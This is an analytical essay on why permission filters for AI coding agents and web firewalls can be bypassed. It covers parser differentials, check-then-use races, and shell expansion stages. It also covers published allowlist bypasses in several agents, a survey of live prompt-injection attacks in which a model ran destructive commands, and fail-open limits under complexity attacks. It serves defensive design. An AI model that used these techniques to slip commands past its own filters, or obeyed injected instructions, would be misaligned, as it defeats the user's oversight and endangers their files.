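If errors are independent, a filter that reads each construct correctly 99.9% of the time would misread at least one construct in 4.9% of inputs with 50 constructs and 63.2% of inputs with 1,000, even though no construct is hard to read by itself.

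In practice, parsing errors are not independent, because a parser usually misreads the same construct in the same way every time. A long input is riskier mainly because it is more likely to contain a construct the parser misreads. The calculation still shows why accuracy on short inputs is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones.

Better parsing helps a lot when the danger comes from honest mistakes. If the error rate falls to one in a million per construct, the chance of a misreading among 1,000 constructs drops to about 0.1%. But an attacker can choose the input and needs only one known member of D that suits their purpose, because the filter will misread it every time. Protection against attackers therefore depends on whether D, or at least its dangerous part, is empty.

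The firewall study suggests that a small D is weak protection. A small D takes more effort to search, which may deter some attackers, but a few hours of automated testing found hundreds of disagreements in widely used products.

Testing also can't show that D is empty. Ali and Smith note that fuzzers aren't guaranteed to find every differential and test only for the kinds their designers thought of. The clean result for AWS WAF is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that AWS WAF parses every request the way the frameworks do.

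A proof would have to establish structural equivalence, which means that the two parsers' grammars accept the same strings and give each one a tree of the same shape. For example, one grammar might group 8 − 3 − 2 as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and another as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Both grammars accept exactly the same expressions, so they are equivalent in the usual, weaker sense, yet this expression belongs to D.

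Unlike ordinary equivalence, structural equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, according to a 1968 result that Ali and Smith cite. The method adds a pair of special brackets to every rule, so that the brackets in each string show its parse tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, and equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars.

This would help only if the filter and the executor had written grammars to compare. Many programs use shotgun parsing instead, and Ali and Smith found one that parsed its input with a text-search tool. Real formats also fit poorly into the textbook classes, so Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith place some of them in a larger hierarchy in *Seventy Years of Parsing*.

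### Syntax, names and time

In most of the cases so far, two components split the same characters into different parts. Components can also split the input the same way but resolve a name in it differently, because what the name refers to depends on the state of the machine. Even if they would resolve the name the same way when the filter checks it, what it refers to can change before the executor uses it.

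Research on system-call interposition covers both problems. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file. An interposition tool intercepts each request and allows or denies it, much as a permission filter does with an agent's tool calls. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel describes the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building one such tool, Janus.

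One mistake in Janus involved its record of which protocol each network connection used, which it kept to enforce rules about protocols. Programs refer to connections by number, and Janus didn't account for a system call that can reassign those numbers. Its record could then list a permitted protocol for a connection that used a forbidden one. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and others reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error for several years. The fix was to get the protocol from the kernel instead of keeping a separate record.

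File names caused similar trouble. A path can be relative to a current folder, or pass through a symbolic link, which redirects it elsewhere. Linux also has a folder whose contents depend on which program is reading it, so a filter that looks up a path there may get a different result than the program it is checking would. Janus at first resolved paths with its own code and got some wrong. Its developers then had the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the monitored program. Garfinkel concluded that "duplicating OS functionality/code should be avoided at all costs".

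A time-of-check-to-time-of-use error occurs when what an input refers to changes after the filter checks it but before the executor uses it. For example, a filter might approve a path that leads to a harmless file, after which another process redirects the path before the kernel opens it. Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent this by forbidding particular operations on symbolic links. Each left another way to redirect the path, because many parts of the file system can affect where a path leads.

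*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) measured how serious such errors were in three interposition systems. Many arguments, such as file names and network addresses, sit in the calling program's memory. The interposition tool copies them to check them, and the kernel later copies them again to use them. If another part of the program changes the memory in between, the tool and the kernel read different values. Of 23 security modules supplied with one of the systems, 16 had at least one vulnerability of this general kind.

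Some of the remaining modules were safe because they checked only the number that identifies the system call. The kernel and the module use the same copy of that number, so they can't read different values.

The results also support the point about averages. In one system, the gap between the two copies often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or less than five millionths of a second on the test machine. In another, it lasted more than 100,000 cycles. An accidental change in such a short interval would be very unlikely, but Watson succeeded every time in both systems. Some of the attacks made the log show a different action from the one that ran, so a reviewer who relied on it would have had no sign that the filter had failed.

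In *Clair Obscur*, operating-system researchers Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou review the pitfalls of interposition and present a system called K23 as a solution. For agents, the gap between checking a call and running it can be far longer than in these experiments, because the call may wait seconds or minutes for a person to approve it while other processes change files.

### Sharing a parser or normalising the input

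Two main methods keep the filter and the executor from parsing an input differently. The filter can use the executor's own parser, or it can convert each input to a canonical form, a single agreed representation of equivalent inputs, and pass only that form to the executor.

If the filter and the executor share a parser, they read the input the same way even when the parser has bugs, so the filter still checks the action that will happen. Their readings can differ even when one company controls all the software. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in Apple's iOS, which stored apps' permissions in XML and read them with at least four different parsers. The parsers treated a malformed comment as ending in different places, so an app could claim a permission that one parser skipped as part of the comment and another accepted.

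Ali and colleagues recommend generating all the parsers for a format from one grammar. They concede that developers have made little use of such tools, and that nobody had studied how usable they are. The filter and the executor must also use the same settings for a shared parser. Sassaman and colleagues cite 2006 vulnerabilities in the PostgreSQL database, in which a validator that treated each byte as one character could read quoted text as continuing past the point where the database read it as ending. As with Dejector, the filter must also be updated when the executor is.

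Normalising inputs, or rewriting them into a canonical form, works even when the filter can't use the executor's parser. The filter and the executor need to agree only on what the canonical forms mean, so it no longer matters if they interpret other inputs differently. A designer can choose canonical forms that avoid every construct parsers are known to interpret differently.

Akhavani and colleagues built a normaliser for multipart requests. It parses each request strictly according to the published standards, keeps only the necessary parts, and writes a new request from them. Its internal data structure can't represent a malformed request, so the normaliser can't produce one. They tried it on 63 of their bypasses, drawn from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8 rewritten requests. The normaliser accepted all the valid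 requests they took from three existing test suites.

That is good evidence that the known bypasses can be prevented, but weaker evidence that no others exist. The team did not fuzz the normaliser, arguing in part that the firewall would block any request other than the bypasses they had found. This assumes that their original search had found every bypass.

Normalising fails if the executor still receives the original input, or if it normalises the input again by different rules. In a 2020 vulnerability in equipment from the network company F5, a front server and a back server normalised web addresses differently. The front server kept a type of optional text that the back server removed, so an address that the front server accepted could lead to a forbidden file on the back server.

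Strict normalising also inconveniences users, because it rejects some inputs that the executor would have handled without trouble. Akhavani and colleagues accept that firewall vendors have to weigh security against customers' compatibility needs. But an agent, unlike an old web browser or a customer's existing software, can rewrite a rejected call in a simpler form.

When an agent's developers design a tool themselves, the simplest arrangement is to parse each call once, check the result, and pass that same result to the executor, so that no second parser is involved. If an existing program accepts only text, the filter can write a canonical command from the structure it checked, as long as the command is simple enough that the filter's parser and the program's parser interpret it the same way.

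Neither method keeps a name's meaning from changing. Watson notes that delivering all the arguments to the kernel in one message would stop their values from changing between check and use, but what those values refer to could still change. The more complete remedy is to check the object itself when it is used. Some operating systems put security checks inside the kernel, which can lock an object while checking and using it. In Garfinkel's later system, Ostia, a trusted process opens each file for the program and hands over the open file, so the program never has to look up the name again. An agent's file tools can work similarly, as Claude Code's do when they confirm an approved path on opening the file. A filter that approves the text of a shell command can't do this, because the shell and the programs it starts look up the names later.

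## Why are shell commands so hard for agents to check?

A shell rewrites a command's text several times before it looks up the name of the program to run. It inserts the values of variables, the names of files on disk and sometimes the output of other programs. A permission filter that compares the original text with a rule therefore checks text that may differ from what the shell runs.

### From text to action

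Most shells, including bash and zsh, follow at least the core of POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems. The standard sets out how a shell processes a command (The Open Group, 2024). This process can be simplified to nine stages, each of which can invalidate an assumption that a rule depends on when it matches the original text.

1. Tokenising: the shell splits the text into words and operators. A word can include quoted spaces or an entire nested command, so a rule that treats every space as the end of a word may put the boundaries in the wrong places.
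2. Alias handling: if someone has defined a short name for a longer piece of text, the shell substitutes the longer text and tokenises that. The first word of the original may no longer be the first word of the command.
3. Parsing: the shell groups the words into commands, loops and conditions. The word "for" starts a loop in one position and is ordinary text in another, so finding a word doesn't reveal its role.
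4. Expansions: the shell replaces variables with their values, a tilde with a home folder, arithmetic with its result and nested commands with their output. The rule matched a variable's name, not its value, and a nested command has no output until the shell runs it.
5. Field splitting: the shell splits the unquoted results of expansions, normally at spaces. A variable containing "annual report" can become two arguments, so the text doesn't show how many arguments the program will get.
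6. Filename expansion: the shell replaces a wildcard with the names of matching files. Which files those are depends on what the folder contains at that moment.
7. Quote removal: the shell deletes the quotation marks. Two words that looked different to the rule may now be identical.
8. Redirection: the shell connects the command's input or output to files, and may empty an existing file to do so. The program's arguments don't include these files, so a program that only reads can be part of a command that writes.
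9. Execution: the shell checks whether the command's name belongs to a built-in command or a user-defined function before it searches a list of folders for a program. The rule matched the name, but the name alone doesn't determine what will run.

The stages also affect one another. POSIX defines a command's name as the first word left after expansion, so the name may come from a variable or another command's output. A rule that checks the first word of the unexpanded text may therefore identify the wrong program.

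POSIX requires a shell to run each complete command in a script before it tokenises the next. This resembles the shotgun parsing that LangSec researchers warn against, except that here the standard requires it. An early command can change the current folder, a variable or an alias, and so change the meaning of the commands that follow. For example, changing folder within the project and running a query in the version-control program git are both read-only actions. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code prompts the user in Manual mode when a line moves to a different folder and then runs git, because git can run scripts stored in the new folder.

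### How much a parser can settle

A filter with a proper parser avoids many of these errors, but the shell language is unusually hard to parse. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) describes a parser built to study the installation scripts of Debian, a Linux distribution. Most compilers split text into tokens first and then parse the tokens. The shell language doesn't allow this, because a token's type depends on its grammatical context. A line break, for example, has four possible interpretations.

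No parser can correctly parse every shell script. For example, a script might define an alias only if another program succeeds, and that alias might determine whether a later word is a keyword. To classify the word, the parser would have to know whether the program succeeds, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. The built-in command eval causes a similar problem. It joins its arguments into a new command at run time, so the finished command may not appear anywhere in the script.

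The alias problem goes away if scripts define aliases only outside conditions and loops. The 2018 paper *Morbig* describes its parser as covering a well-defined subset of the shell language, and Debian's manual page for the parser confirms that it processes alias definitions only at the top level of a script. Aliases affect agents less than this suggests, because a newly started POSIX shell doesn't inherit aliases from the shell that started it.

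These obstacles were rare in Debian's scripts. The parser accepted 31,484 of 31,521 scripts, or 99.88%. Only two aliases appeared, both at the top level, and 30 scripts used eval. Jeannerod and colleagues note that accepting a script doesn't prove that the parser built the right tree for it. Package maintainers wrote these scripts for routine installation work, whereas an attacker can deliberately use one of the rare constructs.

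Even a correct syntax tree shows where each variable is but not its value. About a third of the for loops in the Debian scripts, 1,147 of 3,564, ran over lists that contained variables. A filter would have to find the values of those variables elsewhere in the script or in the state of the machine.

The filter's parser must also agree with the real shell's parser. Bash starts from a formal grammar, but Jeannerod and colleagues counted roughly 5,000 more lines of code to handle the language's peculiarities. *Morbig* describes existing shell parsers as hard to relate to the standard and hard to trust. A filter will probably parse some commands differently from the shell unless it copies the shell's parser and takes on the same code.

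### Simulating the shell

To predict what a parsed command will do, a filter needs the language's semantics, the rules for what each construct does. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) wrote these rules as a program, Smoosh, which also works as an ordinary shell. They found that expansion and execution are mutually recursive, because running a command means expanding its words, which may mean running another command.

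Smoosh can replace the operating system with a simulated one and show each step of a command without touching real files. This gives an estimate of E(x, s), but only for the simulated state s. If the real machine has different files or variables, the command may do something else. Greenberg and Blatt warn that an accurate simulation can include "arbitrarily much of the operating system".

The POSIX standard doesn't settle every case either. The parts relevant to the shell use "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times, and shells may differ at those points. While building Smoosh and comparing it with seven other shells, Greenberg and Blatt found bugs in four of them, including bash, and in the standard and its test suite. Shells also add features to the POSIX core, as *ShellFuzzer* (2024) notes. A filter therefore has to model the particular shell that will run the command, and sometimes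 the version.

*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about analysing commands in advance. Its main example is a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a video game store. As it ran, the script worked out the location of its own folder, stored it in a variable, and then deleted everything inside that folder. The line that deleted the files was the same on every machine, but on some machines the calculation failed and left the variable empty, so the script deleted every file the user had permission to delete.

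ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, warns about this bug. But Lazarek and colleagues show that it can't distinguish a safe fix from an unsafe one when the two differ by a single character that reverses a condition. They propose simulating every path through a script, using descriptions of each program's effects. A language model would help extract these descriptions from the program's documentation, and automated tests would check them. This analysis could show that a deletion never reaches the top folder, whatever the variables contain.

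That is a research proposal, and its designers expect the analysis to be inconclusive in some cases. In those cases, they would monitor the script as it runs and stop it before it does something dangerous.

### When the meaning lies outside the text

Several published flaws in coding agents follow from the stages above, and some are plain parsing errors. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes one in Cursor, an AI code editor. The allowlist check misread a form of expansion, so it missed an unapproved command nested inside an approved one. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0, about three months after the security company reported it.

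In other cases the filter may have parsed the text correctly, but the text alone didn't determine what would happen. Wrappers often cause this problem, because the filter has to identify which of a wrapper's arguments form the inner command it will run, and the conventions differ for every wrapper. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, treated the inner command its filter had extracted as the one that would run. OSV's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that OpenClaw could still run the wrapper with its original arguments, which the wrapper interpreted differently from the filter.

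After the repair, OpenClaw blocks wrappers that reinterpret their arguments in this way. For the rest, it works out the final list of arguments once, then checks and runs that same list, as in the single-parse arrangement described in the previous section. A companion entry, OSV's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass* (2026), rates the flaw as medium severity on the grounds that OpenClaw's allowlists are safety controls for trusted users rather than a barrier against outsiders.

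Claude Code strips one common wrapper only when the wrapper has no options, and otherwise treats the wrapper itself as the command. For several others, such as programs that repeat a command at intervals, a wildcard rule can't approve the call. A user who wants to skip the prompt has to write the whole command in the rule.

Built-in commands are part of the shell itself, so designers who think of commands as separate programs can easily overlook them when building a filter. In Cursor, some built-ins ran without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist, according to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. These built-ins could change environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit from the shell that starts them. Each later command was on the allowlist and looked normal, but its behaviour could depend on a setting that nobody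 had approved. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

A command can also set environment variables for itself, in front of the program's name, and two filters mishandled these. Zed, another code editor, checked the command against its allowlist and approved it, even though the variables could change what the program did. Version 0.229.0 fixed this, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44463 Zed*. Warp, a terminal with built-in agents, checked the command against a denylist before handling the variables, so a denied command could look like a different one. The security company Rapid7 lists a fix from May 2026.

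In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, also ignored these settings when deciding whether a command needed approval. OpenClaw tried to block dangerous variables by name, but its list omitted several that affect how interpreters start, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43584* (2026). OpenClaw corrected the policy in version 2026.4.10. Like any list of exclusions, a list of dangerous variables allows whatever it omits, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder identified.

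If a path contains a symbolic link, a filter can't tell which file it leads to without consulting the file system. Claude Code checked deny rules against only the path in the request, so the agent could read a denied file through a link with another name. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) rates the flaw as low severity and lists version 1.0.120 as the fix.

Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, but an allow rule applies only if both do. Claude Code treats environment variables similarly. A deny rule ignores any variables set in front of a command, while an allow rule ignores only those on a list of known safe variables. Ignoring all variables makes deny rules more reliable, but doing so for allow rules would recreate the flaw in Zed.

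Both of these policies extend the formula for joined commands from parts to readings. If a call x has plausible readings r₁ to rₖ, and R is the rule, the filter can return the strictest result:

F(x) = min(R(r₁), …, R(rₖ)).

If a link has an allowed name but leads to a denied file, the filter checks both paths and denies the request because one of them is denied. This method protects against a misreading only if the filter's list of possible readings includes the one the executor actually uses. A link has only two paths to compare, but a variable of unknown value may have endless possible readings, so the filter has to ask or refuse.

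### A survey of eleven open-source agents

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, examined how eleven popular open-source agents control what reaches the shell. After finding a flaw in one agent, Hermes, the company chose ten others by popularity on GitHub. Its researchers located each agent's command filter in the source code and fed rewritten commands directly to the filter. The rewrites looked harmless as text but produced a forbidden or equally damaging action when the shell processed them. The researchers then tried live attacks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating the agents.

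Adversa AI reports that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable, but only five of those ten had a filter that rewriting a command could defeat. Three had no filter, and two relied on containers, which are isolated, disposable environments.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the command's text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode missed 16 of 16 test cases and Goose 22 of 23; Hermes failed on every type of rewrite |
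| Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 and Roo Code 4 of 18 |
| No command filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | A person's approval was the main safeguard, and automatic modes removed it |
| Disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The user's own files were safe unless the user chose to run without the container |
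| Five-step evaluation | Continue | None of 21 cases gained automatic approval |

The difference between the first two rows supports the case for parsing. Opencode used a parser to separate joined commands, but then compared each part's raw text with its patterns and missed every test case. Cline and Roo Code compared the words after tokenising, which stopped most of the rewrites but missed some nested commands and harmful options.

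Continue, the eleventh agent, does more before it compares a command with any list. It tokenises the command, asks a person for approval if any word contains a variable, and evaluates nested commands the same way, so that a command is never treated more permissively than the commands inside it. It also asks whenever a command sends its output to an interpreter that could run it as a program. Finally, it refuses commands on a list of plainly destructive ones, whatever the user's settings. The first four steps mostly detect what the filter can't work out from the text and refer it to a person. They also produce prompts for harmless commands, such as one that refers to the user's home folder through a variable.

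Continue's protection depended on somebody answering its approval prompts. In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. The automatic mode of its command-line version treats "ask" as "allow", so it blocked only the six commands that Continue refused outright, and the other 18 ran or would have run.

The survey has several limitations. Adversa AI sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results, and it wrote the test cases itself, starting from the flaw in Hermes. The agents faced between 13 and 23 cases each, depending on which were relevant, so their failure counts can't be compared directly. The live attacks used one model on one type of computer. They also worked only if the model followed the injected instructions and the agent ran commands without asking or outside its container. Sonnet reliably refused direct requests to run destructive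 commands, but often complied when the same request looked like part of a routine task.

Adversa AI calls Continue's design sound but lists gaps in it, including some nested commands inside quotation marks and many normally harmless programs that have a destructive option. If these gaps can lead to automatic approval, the filter isn't sound by the definition in the first section. The survey gives good evidence that comparing raw text fails badly against deliberately rewritten commands, but much less evidence about how well Continue would do against an attacker who had studied it.

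### What text rules are still good for

Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called Bash. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a deny or ask rule for Bash covers "the invocation Claude usually produces", not every way of starting the same program, which is why the documentation includes the warning quoted earlier that such a rule isn't a security boundary. For example, a rule that blocks "git push" misses a command with an extra option between "git" and "push".

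Cursor took the same position after the 2025 flaw, telling HiddenLayer that its allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommending its sandbox. Warp relied more heavily on its rules, because its command-line agent ran unattended and outside a sandbox, and used the denylist to pick out the commands that needed confirmation.

Developers can keep improving text checks, as Anthropic does. Its exceptions for read-only commands closely follow the stages of shell evaluation. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts if it can't parse a command, if a wildcard might expand into an option that lets a program write or delete, or if the command changes the variable that controls field splitting or the one that lists program folders. Anthropic added checks on input redirection in version 2.1.257, on another way of writing files in 2.1.269 and on certain listings of running processes in 2.1.290.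 Each addition closes a real gap, but the repeated additions suggest that nobody has a complete list of the gaps.

Text rules work best against honest mistakes, because a model that misunderstands its task will usually write a dangerous command in its usual form, which a deny rule will catch.

Allow rules can also save people from repeatedly approving the same harmless command. They are safest when they specify one complete command with no wildcards. But even an exact rule covers only the command's wording, not the files the command uses. A rule that lets an agent run a project's tests also allows any code in the test files, including code the agent has just written. In one of Adversa AI's live tests, an ordinary build command carried out a harmful instruction from the project's build file.

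Some restrictions are easier to enforce outside the shell. To limit which websites an agent can reach, Anthropic suggests denying the usual command-line download tools and allowing Claude Code's own web tool for chosen domains. The web tool's rule checks the host name in a structured request against the chosen domains, so none of the nine stages applies. The deny rules for the download tools still have the usual gaps. Anthropic advises adding the sandbox's list of permitted network addresses where the restriction must hold.

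## What does a filter do when checking costs too much?

A filter is more accurate if it follows nested commands, resolves links and compares several readings of a call, but these checks take time. The extra time is too short to notice for most inputs, but it can be enormous for a few, and someone who knows how the filter works can often construct such an input. Sending input designed to trigger a program's worst-case running time is called an algorithmic complexity attack.

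### Typical cost and worst case

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, measured this difference in hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them quickly. A hash table computes a number from each item and uses that number to choose one of many short lists, or buckets, so the program has to search only one bucket to find an item. But if every item lands in the same bucket, the program must compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Storing n items can then take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 items.

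This almost never happens by accident. With b buckets, the chance that n random items all land in the same one is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹. But many programs chose the bucket with a fixed, public formula, so an attacker could work out colliding items in advance. Crosby and Wallach prepared about 90,000 short strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. Each version stored the strings meant for the other in under 2 seconds, but took nearly two hours (6,506 seconds for one version and 6,838 for the other) to store the strings meant for it.

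Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, an open-source intrusion detection system. Bro took 0.86 minutes of processor time to handle about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to handle the same number of packets chosen by the attacker. On a live network, an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem made Bro miss 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect. They noted that this would be an excellent way to hide a second attack.

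Smith, Estan and Jha tested that kind of combined attack on Snort, another intrusion detection system. Each Snort rule lists conditions that a packet must meet in sequence. When a later condition fails, Snort goes back and tries the earlier ones at other positions in the packet. If k conditions can each match in many places, the work can grow with the kth power of the packet's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by up to 2ᵏ. In one test, a packet twice as long took almost 16 times as long to process.

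*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) reports that the worst packets took Snort, a network intrusion detection system, 1.5 million times as long to check as average traffic. About 8% of Snort's roughly 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. In a live test, the researchers launched 300 copies of a known intrusion over five minutes, and Snort detected all of them. When they also sent one specially built packet every three seconds, Snort detected none. Apart from high processor use and an occasional warning about something else, it gave no sign of a problem.

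Both teams fixed the algorithm. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, where the program picks its formula at random from a large family when it starts. Any two items are then unlikely to collide, and an attacker who doesn't know the formula can't prepare items that do. In a test on a large set of data, their version processed 33 MB per second, compared with 50 MB per second for the simplest unsafe formula.

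Smith and colleagues changed Snort to record which conditions it had already tried at which positions, so that it never repeated a failed attempt. Snort still found the same matches, but its work now grew at most with the square of the packet's length. It detected all 300 intrusions under the same attack and used less than 0.1% more memory. Snort's developers adopted the repair, and MITRE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2006) lists only versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

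### Catastrophic backtracking

Many filters describe the text they look for with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "one or more digits followed by a full stop". Programs often match these patterns by backtracking. When a pattern allows several ways to read a character, the matcher tries one and comes back to try another if the match fails.

If the pattern offers two choices at every character, a text of n characters has 2ⁿ possible combinations. The table shows how long a matcher making 100 million attempts per second would take to try them all.

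| Characters | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 11 seconds |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 3 hours |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 130 days |

The matcher stops at the first success, so it tries every combination only when the text doesn't match. The slowest texts tend to be near misses, which fit the pattern until the last character. Tests that use only clear matches and clear mismatches can easily miss the problem.

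Some patterns are less extreme but still slow to check. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) counts the steps for a simplified version of one firewall pattern. Matching a 3-character text takes 23 steps, and matching a 22-character text takes 555. If the pattern also requires a final character that the text lacks, the longer text takes 5,353 steps. That is far below 2²² (about 4 million), but a firewall may run thousands of patterns on every request.

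In 1968, Ken Thompson published a way to match patterns without backtracking. His method treats the pattern as a finite automaton and tracks every state the automaton could be in, instead of following one choice at a time. It reads each character once and updates the whole set of states. A pattern with 10 states and a text of 30 characters requires at most 300 state updates, compared with a billion attempts with backtracking. This is called linear-time matching because the time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

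Linear-time engines lack some features that programmers rely on. They generally don't support backreferences, which require one part of a text to repeat an earlier part, because a finite automaton can't check for this. They also tend to leave out lookarounds, which check the text before or after a position without including it in the match. Moving a filter to a linear-time engine may therefore require rewriting some of its rules or checking those conditions with separate code.

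Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 35 papers on this problem and the standard engines of nine programming languages. They rate only Rust and Go as safe, because both use linear-time matching for every pattern. Python had no defence. The other six had partial ones:

- JavaScript (in Node.js) and C# include a linear-time engine, but developers have to switch it on.
- Ruby remembers failed attempts by default, much as the repaired Snort does. It doesn't do so for patterns with the advanced features, and offers a time limit for those instead.
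- Java caches some results, which helps in some cases.
- PHP and Perl cap the amount of work that one match can do.

The survey also tested the engines, with every defence switched on, on patterns that a detection tool had flagged as slow. Exponential slowdowns disappeared in JavaScript and C# but remained in Ruby and Java. Some polynomial slowdowns, which grow more gradually, remained in JavaScript and Java.

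The practical risk from slow regular expressions is disputed. Bhuiyan and colleagues found no public description of a real denial-of-service attack that used them, and the best-known outages were accidents. Many of the papers assume conditions that strongly favour the attacker. In one study, it took texts of 100,000 to 1 million characters to cause a ten-second delay, but two popular web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. Some software maintainers regard reports of the problem as noise.

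That dispute is about whether an attacker can make a website slow or unavailable. For a permission filter, a delay can also affect security, because the program may stop waiting for the filter and run the call anyway.

### From cost to limit to decision

Suppose that checking an input x completely takes c(x) steps, and that the filter can spend at most B steps on it. The filter can't finish checking any input in the set

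U = {x : c(x) > B}.

Let d be the surrounding program's default decision for these inputs. If d is "allow" and U contains even one call with a forbidden effect, the filter is unsound. An attacker can then get a forbidden call allowed by making it take too much computation to check, even if the filter applies every rule correctly.

The size of U depends heavily on the algorithm. With a budget of a million steps, a checker that uses 10 steps per character can finish texts of up to 100,000 characters. A checker that makes 2ⁿ attempts on a text of n characters can finish only texts of up to 19 characters. Doubling the budget raises the first limit to 200,000 characters and the second to 20. Better algorithms therefore help much more than faster machines, but if inputs can be any length, no finite budget makes U empty.

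If a filter's designers set no limit on checking, the system's defaults determine what happens when the filter falls behind. When Bro fell behind, packets waited in a queue until it was full, and the operating system then discarded Bro's copies of new ones. The queue's length became the limit, and packets beyond it went unchecked by default. Bro only watches traffic, like the monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested, so the packets it missed still entered the network. Smith and colleagues point out that a prevention system, which traffic must pass through, would lose those packets instead.

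Some earlier tools avoided slow checks by stopping them after a set time. Smith and colleagues object that this guarantees speed but causes "periodic lapses in detection capability". Stopping early is harmless in some programs. Crosby and Wallach describe a server for looking up internet addresses that stops after searching 100 entries in one bucket and treats the address as missing from its store. The server can then look up the address again. A permission filter that stops early has no equally harmless option, because it must still return some answer about whether the call may run.

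There are four main options, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Decision about unfinished input | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it | The input goes through without a complete check | The owner of the protected system, and anyone whose data it holds |
| Block it | The input goes no further, even if it is harmless | People with legitimate large or complex inputs, and the staff who help them |
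| Check the part that fits | A harmful beginning may be caught, but the rest goes through unread | Mostly the same people as for "pass", who may also believe the check was complete |
| Escalate it | A person or a stronger reviewer decides | The reviewer, whoever pays for the review, and the user who waits |

Checking only the part of an input that fits within the filter's limit reduces the risk from accidents, since a mistake is about as likely to be near the beginning as near the end. It protects much less against an attacker, who can put the harmful part past the limit. Escalation works only if the reviewer has the time and ability to check what the filter couldn't. It is more practical for an agent that can wait for an answer than for a website that has to respond in a fraction of a second.

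A limit can also be part of a complete check. By default, the Apache web server refuses requests with more than 100 header fields. The work for one of its operations grows with the square of the number of repeated fields, but with at most 100 fields, that work is too small to matter. The server can therefore handle every request it accepts, even in the worst case.

### Size limits in web application firewalls

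Makers of web application firewalls document this choice in detail. AWS WAF, the firewall of Amazon's cloud-computing business, receives only the first part of a large request from the services it protects. For two of these services, AWS says the firewall can inspect the first 8 KB of the body, the part of a request that carries data such as form entries. For several others, including a gateway that connects AI agents to tools, the default limit is 16 KB, and customers can raise it to 64 KB. If the firewall allows a request, the website receives all of it, including the part the firewall never received.

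AWS gives the example of an 8,500-byte request body with an 8 KB inspection limit. The firewall inspects the first 8,192 bytes and leaves the last 308 unread. Those 308 bytes are 3.6% of the body, but many attacks would fit in them. The firewall also inspects only the first 200 headers, so if a request has 205, it can't inspect the last five.

Customers choose what each rule does with an oversize request. The table shows what a rule that blocks one kind of attack does with the same 8,500-byte body under each of the three settings.

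| Setting | What the rule does | If the attack is in the last 308 bytes | If the body is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the first 8,192 bytes | The rule misses it | The rule lets it pass |
| Match | Treats the request as an attack without inspecting it | The rule blocks it | The rule blocks it |
| No match | Treats the request as harmless without inspecting it | The rule misses it | The rule lets it pass |

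For a blocking rule, "No match" is weaker than "Continue", because it also misses attacks in the first 8,192 bytes. But if the firewall blocks everything by default and a rule allows certain requests, "Match" would allow an oversize request without inspecting it, so AWS advises "No match" for that rule. A customer therefore can't tell from the setting's name alone whether the firewall will fail open.

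Customers who use the AWS console have to choose one of the three settings. For those who configure the firewall any other way, the default is "Continue". An engineer who scripts a blocking rule without considering oversize requests will therefore get only a partial check of them.

AWS also supplies a set of ready-made rules, one of which blocks bodies larger than 8 KB. This rule can block legitimate uploads, so AWS explains how to exempt a site's upload page. Large requests to that page then get through, and the firewall can't inspect all of their contents. Customers can raise the inspection limit where the service allows it, but according to AWS, they pay extra for each request with a body over the default 16 KB. AWS (2024) announced that it was raising the default for several services from 8 KB to 16 KB at no extra charge.

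Microsoft's Azure firewall has two separate limits. The inspection limit, I, sets how much of a request body the firewall reads, and the enforcement limit, S, sets the largest body it accepts. When S is larger than I, the firewall can leave up to S − I bytes of an accepted body unread. Microsoft recommends setting the limits to the same value, so that the firewall either reads the whole body or blocks the request. It also notes that some customers might choose a lower inspection limit to reduce delay, but warns them to do so cautiously.

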